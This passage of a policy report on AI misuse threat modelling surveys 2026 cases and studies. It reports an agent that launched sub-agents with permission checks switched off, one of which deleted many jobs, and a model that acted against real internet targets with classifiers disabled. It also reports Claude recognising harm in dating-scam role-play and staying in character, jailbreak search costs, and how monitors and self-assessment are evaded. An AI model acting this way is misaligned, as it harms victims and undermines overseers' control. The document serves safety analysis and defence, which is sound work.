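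A lack of flags can also be a warning. Red-teamers on these platforms requested dangerous content as part of their job, and Sonnet 5 later found hundreds of high-risk transcripts from them. Working classifiers should have recorded many of those conversations at the time. If the log shows no flags from such a platform for months, it is more likely that the logging is broken than that nobody is requesting dangerous content.

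An inventory that also recorded which models each platform's keys could access might have limited the damage, because someone could then have asked why a data-labelling platform needed Mythos Preview. It would not have fixed the flaw that gave the contractors their key.

Employees and outside testers also belong in the inventory. ai.rud.is describes another case from the August report, in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log started an agent on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent launched others with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The deletions alerted Anthropic, which had no monitoring record to show whether they were a mistake. Reduced safeguards also contributed to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model acted against real targets on the internet during a UK government cyber test with its cyber classifiers disabled.

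Anthropic has since begun to close some of these paths. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is still building to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. It says it disclosed its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. When The Next Web covered the report in August, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

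## Harms that cyber and biology safeguards do not address

A classifier can run on every access path and still miss a harm, because it looks only for the subjects its designers chose. When Anthropic published the four categories for Fable 5's cyber classifiers in July 2026, it added a list of related activities that those classifiers do not cover:

- fraud and scams, including social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or information) with no malware or other cyber element
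- general financial and cryptocurrency crime, including theft from crypto wallets
- web scraping, automated purchasing, and getting past the puzzles and other checks that websites use to keep out bots
- modifying video games and cheating at them

Whether the classifiers cover an attack depends on the technique used, regardless of the damage. An email that installs a program to steal the keys to a crypto wallet counts as prohibited use because it delivers malware, whereas an email that persuades the owner to transfer the same money is outside the classifiers' scope, even though the victim loses just as much. That boundary is sensible for a classifier trained to recognise hacking.

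### What covers the excluded harms

Anthropic explained that separate classifiers block some of these activities and that it does not consider others harmful, but it did not specify which activities fall into each group. Only the general protections (access controls, trained refusals and monitoring after the fact) cover activities that have no classifier of their own.

Anthropic also prepares these protections differently. According to *Building safeguards for Claude*, the company defines threat models and tests uplift with governments and private companies for cyberattacks, high-yield explosives and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm, it tests whether Claude follows the usage policy. A policy test can show that Claude refuses a bad request, but it doesn't measure how much someone gains from the requests Claude accepts.

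Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 gives some idea of how the general protections performed. Five of the seven harm areas it covers are neither cyber nor biology. The table shows one or two cases from each of four of those five areas.

| Operation | What Claude refused or the safeguards blocked | What Claude did anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian security units spying on citizens | Explicit requests for profiling and propaganda | Helped build surveillance tools, including a browser extension that harvested identities |
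| Chinese police academic working on "stability maintenance" | The first request for a weekly report | After another prompt, wrote guidance naming ten private citizens to target for "control" |
| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Naming real people as militants | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts requiring political loyalty |
| Network of fake dating profiles | Almost nothing | Sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
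| Missile developers in Yemen | Many requests | Wrote and tuned guidance software |

Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building spyware. The safeguards were much less effective when the same user split the work into small web-development jobs.

### Surveillance, propaganda, fraud and weapons

The largest surveillance project was built by a consultant in Mali working alone, who used Claude to create a platform for the state intelligence service covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. At the operator's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Claude wrote the software but did not analyse anyone's calls, so a detector looking for dossiers on named people might have found little. The platform was already running on local computers with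 other models when Anthropic banned the account, so the ban did not affect it.

The nine influence operations mostly failed to find an audience. A French advertising agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and hardly anyone reacted to them. The operations with the widest reach supplied material to Russian state broadcasters and other outlets that already had audiences. This suggests that producing content, which AI had made easier, wasn't the main obstacle. An operation can do harm without a large audience, though. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had an AI agent study about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts and then hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI.

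The dating-app network found victims easily because they had signed up to talk to someone. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 apps with over 4,700 AI personas, and at least 25,000 people talked to them in two weeks. Claude sent roughly 90 messages per person. The studio also used real workers for video calls, about one for every three AI personas, and charged users for messages and matches. Each conversation looked to Claude like ordinary role-play, with no sign of the payments or the deception. In a few of the sampled conversations, Claude's reasoning recognised the harm but it stayed in character, including in some where the user had disclosed serious illness or acute distress.

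In the conventional weapons cases, the users already had expertise and equipment, as the virologists did. The group in Yemen was working on a guided rocket and two missile programmes. It test-fired the rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. A team of Russian freelancers wrote software for a drone swarm whose onboard model could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval.

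Anthropic describes this as a category of misuse that is new since its November 2025 report, and it has recently launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The classifiers may stop the next such group, but the group in Yemen has already built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

### The Russian purchasing manager

A weapons classifier would have had little to detect in another of the September cases. The user, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, was buying goods with both civilian and military uses, likely for Russian government and defence customers. The orders included German-made magnetometers, several thousand space-grade solar wafers, and oxygen systems for aircrew. European trade controls blocked direct supply of some of these goods.

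Claude mostly did office work. It looked for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in three languages, wrote tender specifications, and compared prices for roughly 40 items per tender. It also calculated how much each intermediary would add to the price. Anthropic writes that cases like this are hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane".

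Taken together, the requests were much less ordinary. A physics laboratory might well ask a Chinese distributor for a German magnetometer. It would have less reason to hide the end user, describe itself only as an unnamed research organisation, and have the goods delivered to Russia through a third country. A reviewer needs the account's history and some knowledge of trade controls to recognise the pattern.

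The user also revealed the scheme's purpose in briefings for the bureau's director, which Claude helped write. The user described the scheme as a way around European controls and called the third country a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". A monitor that covered sanctions evasion could have flagged these briefings and led a reviewer to the harmless-looking emails. This actor was a buyer rather than the kind of engineer that threat scenarios about weapons tend to describe.

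### A lone attacker in Las Vegas

One person with legal materials and a few ordinary questions can also cause harm. On 1 January 2025, a US Army soldier, Matthew Livelsberger, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the truck exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT to ask about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warnings against harmful or illegal activity, and that the company was helping the investigators.

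If OpenAI's description is right, the uplift was close to zero, and no frontier framework would count an attack of this size as catastrophic. Refusing such questions would also affect many people who mean no harm, since explosive targets are legal for shooting practice in much of the United States. The stronger reason to include lone attackers in a threat scenario is that some will reveal more than he did, and the developer needs to have decided in advance who reads the flagged conversation and when to call the police.

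### Persuasion in an experiment and in ordinary use

Persuasion can serve scams, propaganda and ordinary politics, so it doesn't fit neatly into any one category. Two 2026 studies gave very different impressions of how dangerous it is.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in the UK rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The treatment conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap.

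The models' advantage seems to have come from how much information they supplied. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people were poor at telling them apart.

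In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. The effect on political opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months.

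These people had agreed to a conversation with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

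The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted it by 0.36. If basic income had been on a ballot, support would have changed by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is compatible with no effect.

Velez and colleagues attribute the weak covert effect mainly to a lack of opportunities to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation that mentioned it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the app, but 40% of the group still never encountered the subject. But lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation. Even if the entire effect came from the 60% who did encounter it, their average effect would be about 0.06 standard deviations, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also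 brief, because the chatbot had instructions to mention the policy only in passing and at most once per relevant session.

The leading companies handle this risk differently. OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind added a harmful manipulation threshold in September 2025 for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. Anthropic also assesses harmful manipulation under its Frontier Compliance Framework, according to its *Voluntary commitments*.

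The covert experiment gives OpenAI's decision some support, at least for a scenario in which a company quietly steers the users of a general chatbot. It is much less reassuring about the dating apps, where people came for conversation and kept returning. Those conversations were closer to the ones Hackenburg and colleagues studied, but they also involved a supposed relationship. A threat scenario for persuasion therefore has to state how the persuader reaches people and how long they will stay, as well as how convincing the model is.

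### Monitoring without a fixed subject

Writing a separate classifier for every harm in this section would be slow, and someone would have to think of each harm first. Anthropic's self-assessment method, published in October 2026, avoids part of this problem by having Claude review each conversation. In response to a short added instruction, Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what type of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

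The check adds little computation because it reuses intermediate results that the model still has in memory from processing the conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, puts the extra computation at under 2%. A separate safety model would have to read the whole conversation again.

Zhang and colleagues compared the method on Fable 5 with a stronger classifier that judges conversations using detailed instructions. Self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also flagged 1% of the conversations that the classifier considered harmless. Because the classifier is also an AI system, misuse that both systems overlook doesn't lower the detection rates.

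A 1% false-positive rate still produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, self-assessment would flag 780 of them and 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 14 would be correct. Anthropic could hardly ban people on that basis. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team.

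凤凰网 also describes two cases outside the cyber and biology categories that the method found after other tools had missed them. One business customer's traffic contained more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, the method led to the discovery of a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance scams, in which scammers win victims' trust and then persuade them to invest. The best evidence that the method can detect harms it was not trained to find comes from a test in which the developers removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. The method still caught nearly as much of the missing type.

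It has several weaknesses, though:

- It works badly as a real-time block. In a test reported by 凤凰网, blocking on the basis of self-assessment reduced attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which attempts failed and adjust. Anthropic therefore uses it for monitoring, after the user already has the answer.
- Its quality depends on the model. At the same 1% false-positive rate, the largest of four models tested caught 96% of violations and the smallest about 16%. Many of the September cases involved Anthropic's smaller models.
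- It isn't independent. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a prompt that has fooled the model into helping may also fool it when it reviews the conversation.

O'Shei's objection is a good reason to also keep separate classifiers, as Anthropic does. It is a weaker reason to reject the method, because the dating-app personas sometimes recognised harm in their reasoning and continued anyway. A model that does this might report the conversation if asked about it in a separate instruction. But most of the dating-app conversations contained no visible deception, so Anthropic would still have had to notice that one operator was running thousands of them.

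In November, Anthropic began a public test of a tool for customers with zero-retention agreements. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, writes that the tool flags misuse spread over many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. This should help a company whose key has been stolen. It would help much less when the customer itself is evading the safeguards, as the virologists' platform was, unless Anthropic also received the flags.

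### How broad the threat scenarios should be

Anthropic's first framework, the 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in direct damage. It called broader harms to society important but did not cover them.

There are good reasons to limit which harms the safeguards cover. A successful biological attack could kill more people than years of scams. Specialists who can judge such risks are scarce, and every additional scenario takes up their time. Blocking more subjects also hurts ordinary users, as Fable 5's biology classifier did when it diverted questions about blood tests. A classifier broad enough to stop the Iranian spyware developer's small web-development jobs would probably interfere with many honest web developers.

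But a threshold for single catastrophes ignores smaller harms however often they happen. The $6.3 billion Binance theft would have to happen more than 30 times to reach even $200 billion. Fraud against ordinary people comes in much smaller amounts, but many small scams can add up to a large total. Some harms don't fit the measure. A platform that monitors 25 million SIM cards may not directly kill anyone or destroy any property, yet it can make political opposition dangerous across a whole country.

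A narrow list is also slow to include new kinds of misuse. Anthropic found users developing guidance software and drone swarms before it launched its weapons classifiers. It could respond only because its investigators were looking for misuse outside the subjects its classifiers blocked.

The arguments for a narrow focus are strongest for blocking, where each mistake denies a user an answer. They are much weaker for writing threat scenarios and monitoring, which can cover fraud, surveillance and persuasion without refusing anyone's request. Monitoring's main drawbacks are the loss of privacy and the burden on staff who review the flags. It works best against harms that take time, such as a scam that needs weeks of messages. When software would keep working after a ban, as in Mali, the AI developer has to recognise the project while the user is still building it.

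## Users who switch to a less protected or downloadable model

Anthropic's ban had no effect on the surveillance platform in Mali because the platform already ran on other models. In a threat scenario where only one model is available, the ban would still count as a success. In the shed example, if the model refuses to tell the burglar how to open the padlock, the burglar may ask another company's model, or download one and remove its safeguards. A scenario that ends at the refusal leaves this out, so the developer records a failed attempt. How much the refusal achieved depends on how much the other model can tell the burglar about padlocks and how hard it is to get an answer from it.

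FAR.AI's researchers switched models themselves while preparing the *AI Security Leaderboard*, their July 2026 comparison of safeguards. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, wrote most of the hundreds of harmful requests they needed for testing. They also used open-weight models to rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

### The search for universal jailbreaks

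FAR.AI studied how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject. The team used 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. It drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

The full test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects. Running every combination on all of them would have cost too much, so the team narrowed the field in three rounds. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of all 72. Automated graders judged the answers. The researchers checked 600 answers by hand and found that the graders had counted 2.3% of the harmless answers as successes but missed 23.6% of the real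 successes, so the totals are probably too low.

Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's choices worked far more often, with 385 of the 500 succeeding on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither method found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

FAR.AI then estimated what a careful attacker would pay in model fees to find a first universal jailbreak:

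| Subject | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

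The attacker in this estimate tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if it fails on more than half, and otherwise runs it on 95 more to check that it is reliable. Suppose each request costs 5 cents and one combination in ten passes the first check. An average combination then takes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 requests, or about 88 cents. If one combination in 100 is a universal jailbreak, the attacker can expect to try 100 and spend about $88. FAR.AI raises the estimate when the successful combinations closely resemble each other, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas.

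A simpler measure, total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The $58 buys a jailbreak that is universal in at least one subject, and no combination was universal in biology. The results therefore don't support the statement in FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 is enough for an attack on Grok that worked "across every domain we tested". The two measures also differ on where Grok is weakest. Cyber is cheapest by the simple average, at $24, but it is the most expensive of Grok's four broken subjects in the table. This may be because many of the cyber jailbreaks were variants of the same idea.

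All these prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

### What it means to find no jailbreak

If a model resists every combination tested, the number of attempts needed to break it is still unknown, because the attacker might need one more or might never succeed. FAR.AI therefore uses a statistical rule of thumb to give a lower bound. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 work, and that a random search would take at least 333 attempts on average.

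The bound is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 is better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either is better protected against biological misuse than Grok 4.5. It also covers only the combinations FAR.AI could have drawn, which excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Those attacks cost more to run but can be particularly effective against well-protected models.

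An attacker may not need a universal jailbreak. Before Fable 5's launch, UK government testers got it to answer single questions about software flaws within hours. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) ran covert tests in spring 2026 and obtained feasible attack plans from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in under 12 hours each, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). These results show that a single answer can be easy to get even when a universal jailbreak is hard to develop. Two of the plans involved a bomb and the other two an attack on the electrical grid, but GAO didn't disclose which platform produced which plan, so the results can't be used to rank the platforms.

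### Protection that depends on the subject and the date

All four models in the table held up in biology, probably in part because the companies filter that subject most heavily. When FAR.AI sent its requests without a jailbreak, Google's system blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before Gemini 3.1 Pro could answer, but none of the radiological, explosives or cyber ones. Grok's system blocked more than 80% of the biological requests and 39% of the chemical ones, but under 10% in the other subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every jailbreak even though its system blocked very few chemical requests before the model could answer, so other protections can also be effective.

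Without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 180 most technical requests at least once in ten tries, including 7 of the 36 about radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that lists the alternatives to its own model therefore has to list them by subject. A user who had been refused help would have gained little by switching to Grok in July if the request was about a virus, but might have gained a lot if it was about a radiological weapon.

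The list also goes out of date. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio has a test, BioTIER, with 398 hazardous biology questions that models should refuse for the general public and 144 harmless ones they should answer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the hazardous questions rose by almost 30% in about three months, after Google added a filter outside the model. This may be the filter that FAR.AI encountered. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 began to refuse less. SecureBio now repeats the test regularly (*Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance*, 2026), and most models' results were stable between early October and early November.

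### Gray Swan's break rates

The security company Gray Swan measures how often attacks succeed, instead of how much it costs to find a reliable one. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covered 54 models for chemical and biological misuse. It listed these break rates for three leading models released in November:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
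| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Each figure is the chance of a break "within one attempt", so a rate of 2.9% means that about 3 attempts in 100 get past the safeguards. Attackers can try again, so more than 3 in 100 of them may succeed. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one biological break after about 24 attempts on Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon.

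Gray Swan's public contests, which count each message from a user as an attempt, show that real attempts aren't independent. In one set of results, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If attempts were independent, almost anyone who made that many would have succeeded at least once, but only 1,179 people, about a quarter, did. Some of the others may have given up early, but skill or persistence clearly matters. An attempt in the chemical and biological tests may also involve more work than a single message, because some of those attacks run over several turns.

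The tracker's rates therefore shouldn't be compared directly with FAR.AI's results. Gray Swan counts an attack as a break if it gets one harmful answer, while FAR.AI would discard that attack unless it also worked on most other requests in the subject. This difference may help explain why all three models in Gray Swan's table did slightly worse in biology than in chemistry, although biology was the best-protected subject in FAR.AI's tests.

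### Models anyone can download

The companies in both tables run their own models, so they can add a filter, as Google did, or close an account. They lose these options when they publish a model's weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that users can trivially disable filters that sit outside an open-weight model. Users can also remove the refusals trained into the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they choose.

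Many open-weight models refuse few hazardous requests even before anyone alters them. In SecureBio's tests of 52 models, the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the hazardous biology questions, while the most cautious closed model refused nearly all of them.

Removing dangerous material from the training data looks like the most promising protection a developer can build into an open-weight model. According to the Singapore Consensus, a model trained without text about biological hazards was more than ten times as resistant to relearning that knowledge as models protected by later training. Methods that try to remove knowledge a model has already learned lasted only a few hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. However, a determined user can still supply the missing text to a filtered model.

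Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that after releasing an open-weight model, a developer can't see who uses it, trace misuse back to a source or make users install a corrected version. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which develops open-weight models. Since open-weight developers can't rely on safeguards after release, the framework recommends that their capability warnings trigger at a lower level than those of closed-model developers.

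Running and fine-tuning the largest open models still takes expertise and expensive hardware. Tse and colleagues conclude that the added risk from these models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motivation to remove safeguards. But only one person has to remove them, because others can then download the altered copy. Releasing an open model can also make similar closed models less secure, because attackers may use it to look for weaknesses in them.

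*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) opposes restricting open-weight models, arguing that fine-tuning is the real weakness and that closed models share it. Researchers had used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, much as they had with the open-weight Llama 2. This is a good reason to guard fine-tuning services but a weaker reason to treat the two kinds of release alike, because a company that runs the service can inspect the training data, keep its classifiers on and withdraw the altered model.

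### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls the method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, OpenAI trained the model by trial and error on tasks related to creating a threat, and let it browse the web. For cyber, it trained the model as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

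They then compared the altered gpt-oss with closed and open models. It performed worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's "High" threshold in both subjects. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Comparing the model with o3 relates it to a fixed threshold, while comparing it with other open models shows how much the release adds to what people can already download. The margins in biology were small. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that, on a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model, and the best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

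These results show what one model could do in mid-2025, but little about the much stronger open models of late 2026 or what someone could make of gpt-oss with newer training methods. The method remains more useful than the results, but few developers seem to have adopted it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which appeared a year after the test, identified no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues made worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step in their framework. Z.AI co-wrote that framework, and its next releases will show whether it follows it.

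In the most recent test of a model with its safeguards removed, SecureBio examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, for OpenAI in October and November. One version had no biological safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes the model as highly capable in biology, though not a clear step up from earlier models. With the outside classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, and OpenAI corrected this before release. The version with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the classifiers would have compensated for the fault. A downloaded open-weight model has no such second layer. The versions SecureBio tested also shared the same underlying model, so the test did not measure how much more dangerous harmful training could have made it, which the gpt-oss test was designed to measure.

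### Choosing the attacker before the test

Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project at Tsinghua University posted in August 2026, starts from the observation that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. It describes an attacker by six attributes, each with several levels drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and cybersecurity. Applied to a fine-tuning test, the attributes would settle questions like these:

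| Attribute | Question for the testers |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can the attacker retrain a model, or only run a copy that somebody else has altered? |
| Prior domain knowledge | Can they write good training examples and recognise a wrong answer? |
| Organisational capacity | Is this one person or a team that can divide the work? |
| Operational infrastructure | What computers, laboratories and other equipment do they have? |
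| Financial capacity | How much computing time and expert help can they pay for? |
| Time horizon | Do they have days, months or years? |

The developer would fix the answers before testing, as medical researchers register the analysis for a trial before they see the data. It then couldn't look at an alarming result and decide that no realistic attacker would have had so much computing time. Outsiders could also tell whether two developers had tested against similar attackers.

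In OpenAI's test, the company's researchers stood in for a very capable attacker, since they were experts at training models and had built special environments for the purpose. A low score under those conditions is reassuring about weaker attackers too, but a high score would have been harder to interpret, because it might have meant that only a well-equipped laboratory could make the model dangerous. By testing several attacker profiles, a developer could find out how capable an attacker must be to do so.

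A single profile can be misleading, though, when different people do different parts of the work. An expert can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which a novice can then use. From the novice's profile, testers would correctly conclude that the novice couldn't remove the safeguards, but the novice no longer needs to. Testers could instead describe the person who alters the model separately from the person who uses it.

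Changes over time are also difficult to account for. A closed model's developer can revise its assumptions each year and change the safeguards to match. An open model's weights remain available while computing gets cheaper and training methods improve, so an attack that only a rich organisation can afford at release may later be within an individual's reach. The taxonomy also needs a separate description of the baseline, because none of its six attributes covers which other models the attacker can already use.

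### Whether a safeguard matters when another model will answer

SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open ones by around four months. It concludes that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if highly capable, permissive open models are freely available. On this view, a refusal delays an attacker by a few minutes and deprives honest researchers of a useful tool.

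The strength of this argument depends on the user. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of decisions to release or withhold an AI model's weights. Withholding delays only people who have no adequate substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, the chance that it still lacks one after t years is e^(−λt). Multiplying this chance by the AI model's usefulness to the group gives the capability that release would add at that date.

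At Commey's illustrative rates, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average, and defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still lack a substitute. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release would give more new capability to defenders than to these attackers, who are the ones people worry about most. But opportunistic attackers, who have few other routes, would gain almost the full benefit. Commey stresses that these results don't settle whether release is better, since that also depends on how much harm each group does, how well defenders use the model and what can't be undone.

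A safeguard works much like withholding a model, because it delays people who have no good alternative. The virologists' platform in Anthropic's first biological case could automatically reroute refused prompts to a competitor, so refusals barely slowed its users. But a person acting alone on impulse may never try a second model.

Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. A model that can find software flaws may still be unable to carry out an intrusion. A safeguard achieves little if open models already have the skill it guards, but much more if only the newest closed models have it, because attackers then have to wait for open models to catch up. Four months is enough time to repair a lot of software, but far too little to prepare a country for a new virus. As long as closed models stay ahead, each new one brings skills that open models lack for a while, so attackers face a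 new delay.

Refusals can help with detection too. FAR.AI describes what follows a refusal as a race in which the attacker may find a weak model first, give up, or attract someone's attention. The blocked grant application, for example, led Anthropic to the virologists' platform. Refusals only help in this way if the attacker starts with a monitored model and someone follows up the warning. If the attacker starts with a downloaded model, no AI company will see the attempts.

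### How the argument can excuse everyone

Suppose that 100 people a year want help with a dangerous task, and four companies offer equally capable models without safeguards. If only one company added a safeguard, all 100 people would go to the other three, so the safeguard would prevent nothing. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no risk, even though safeguards on all four models might stop 80 of the 100 people from getting help.

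Developers of open-weight models can each use the argument in turn, which leads to risk creep. A later developer can include gpt-oss in its own comparison and find another slight increase in risk. If it reports only that comparison, without a fixed threshold like the one behind OpenAI's comparison with o3, the increases can add up unnoticed.

A developer can expose the problem by making the estimate twice, first with other models as they are and then as if every other developer had protected its model equally well. In the example, the first estimate is 0 and the second is 80. The second shows what the company's safeguard would contribute to a shared effort, such as FAR.AI's proposed Minimal Standard for all developers. A company that makes the second estimate can't report that there is nothing to prevent, though the estimate doesn't oblige it to act alone however great the burden.

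The first estimate also has to name the alternatives and show that they can do the task, as Anthropic did in the Fable 5 dispute. If another company runs the alternative model, the result may hold only for months, because that company can add a filter, as Google did. People who have already downloaded a capable open-weight model, however, can keep using it regardless of later safeguards elsewhere.

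## Building scenarios that can be checked

Zhang's attacker profiles would define one part of a threat scenario before testing begins. Other proposals structure the whole scenario, from the actor to the harm, so that outsiders can see its assumptions and dispute a particular step or number.

### From an outline to a chain of steps

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI describe a threat in three parts: the deployment environment, the threat source and the capability that enables the harm. In the shed example, these would be the free public app, the burglar and the model's knowledge of padlocks. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses this method to set two kinds of limit. Red lines are outcomes the lab considers unacceptable. Yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes, and they serve as early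 warnings. If a model has crossed neither line, the developer can release it with routine monitoring. If it has crossed only the yellow line, the developer should strengthen the safeguards and control the release. Once a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment until the developer has reduced the risk.

The lab tested 18 models in 2025 and found that none had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the lab could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. It wrote that any further claim would need detailed threat modelling.

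A three-part outline makes analysts consider who might misuse a model and where. If Anthropic's analysts had needed to name a deployment environment for every group of users, they might have thought of the contractor platforms. But the outline doesn't include a baseline or divide an attack into steps. For example, one of the lab's tests measures whether a model can find mistakes in a biological protocol. To judge how much closer that ability brings someone to a weapon, an analyst has to know what else that person must do.

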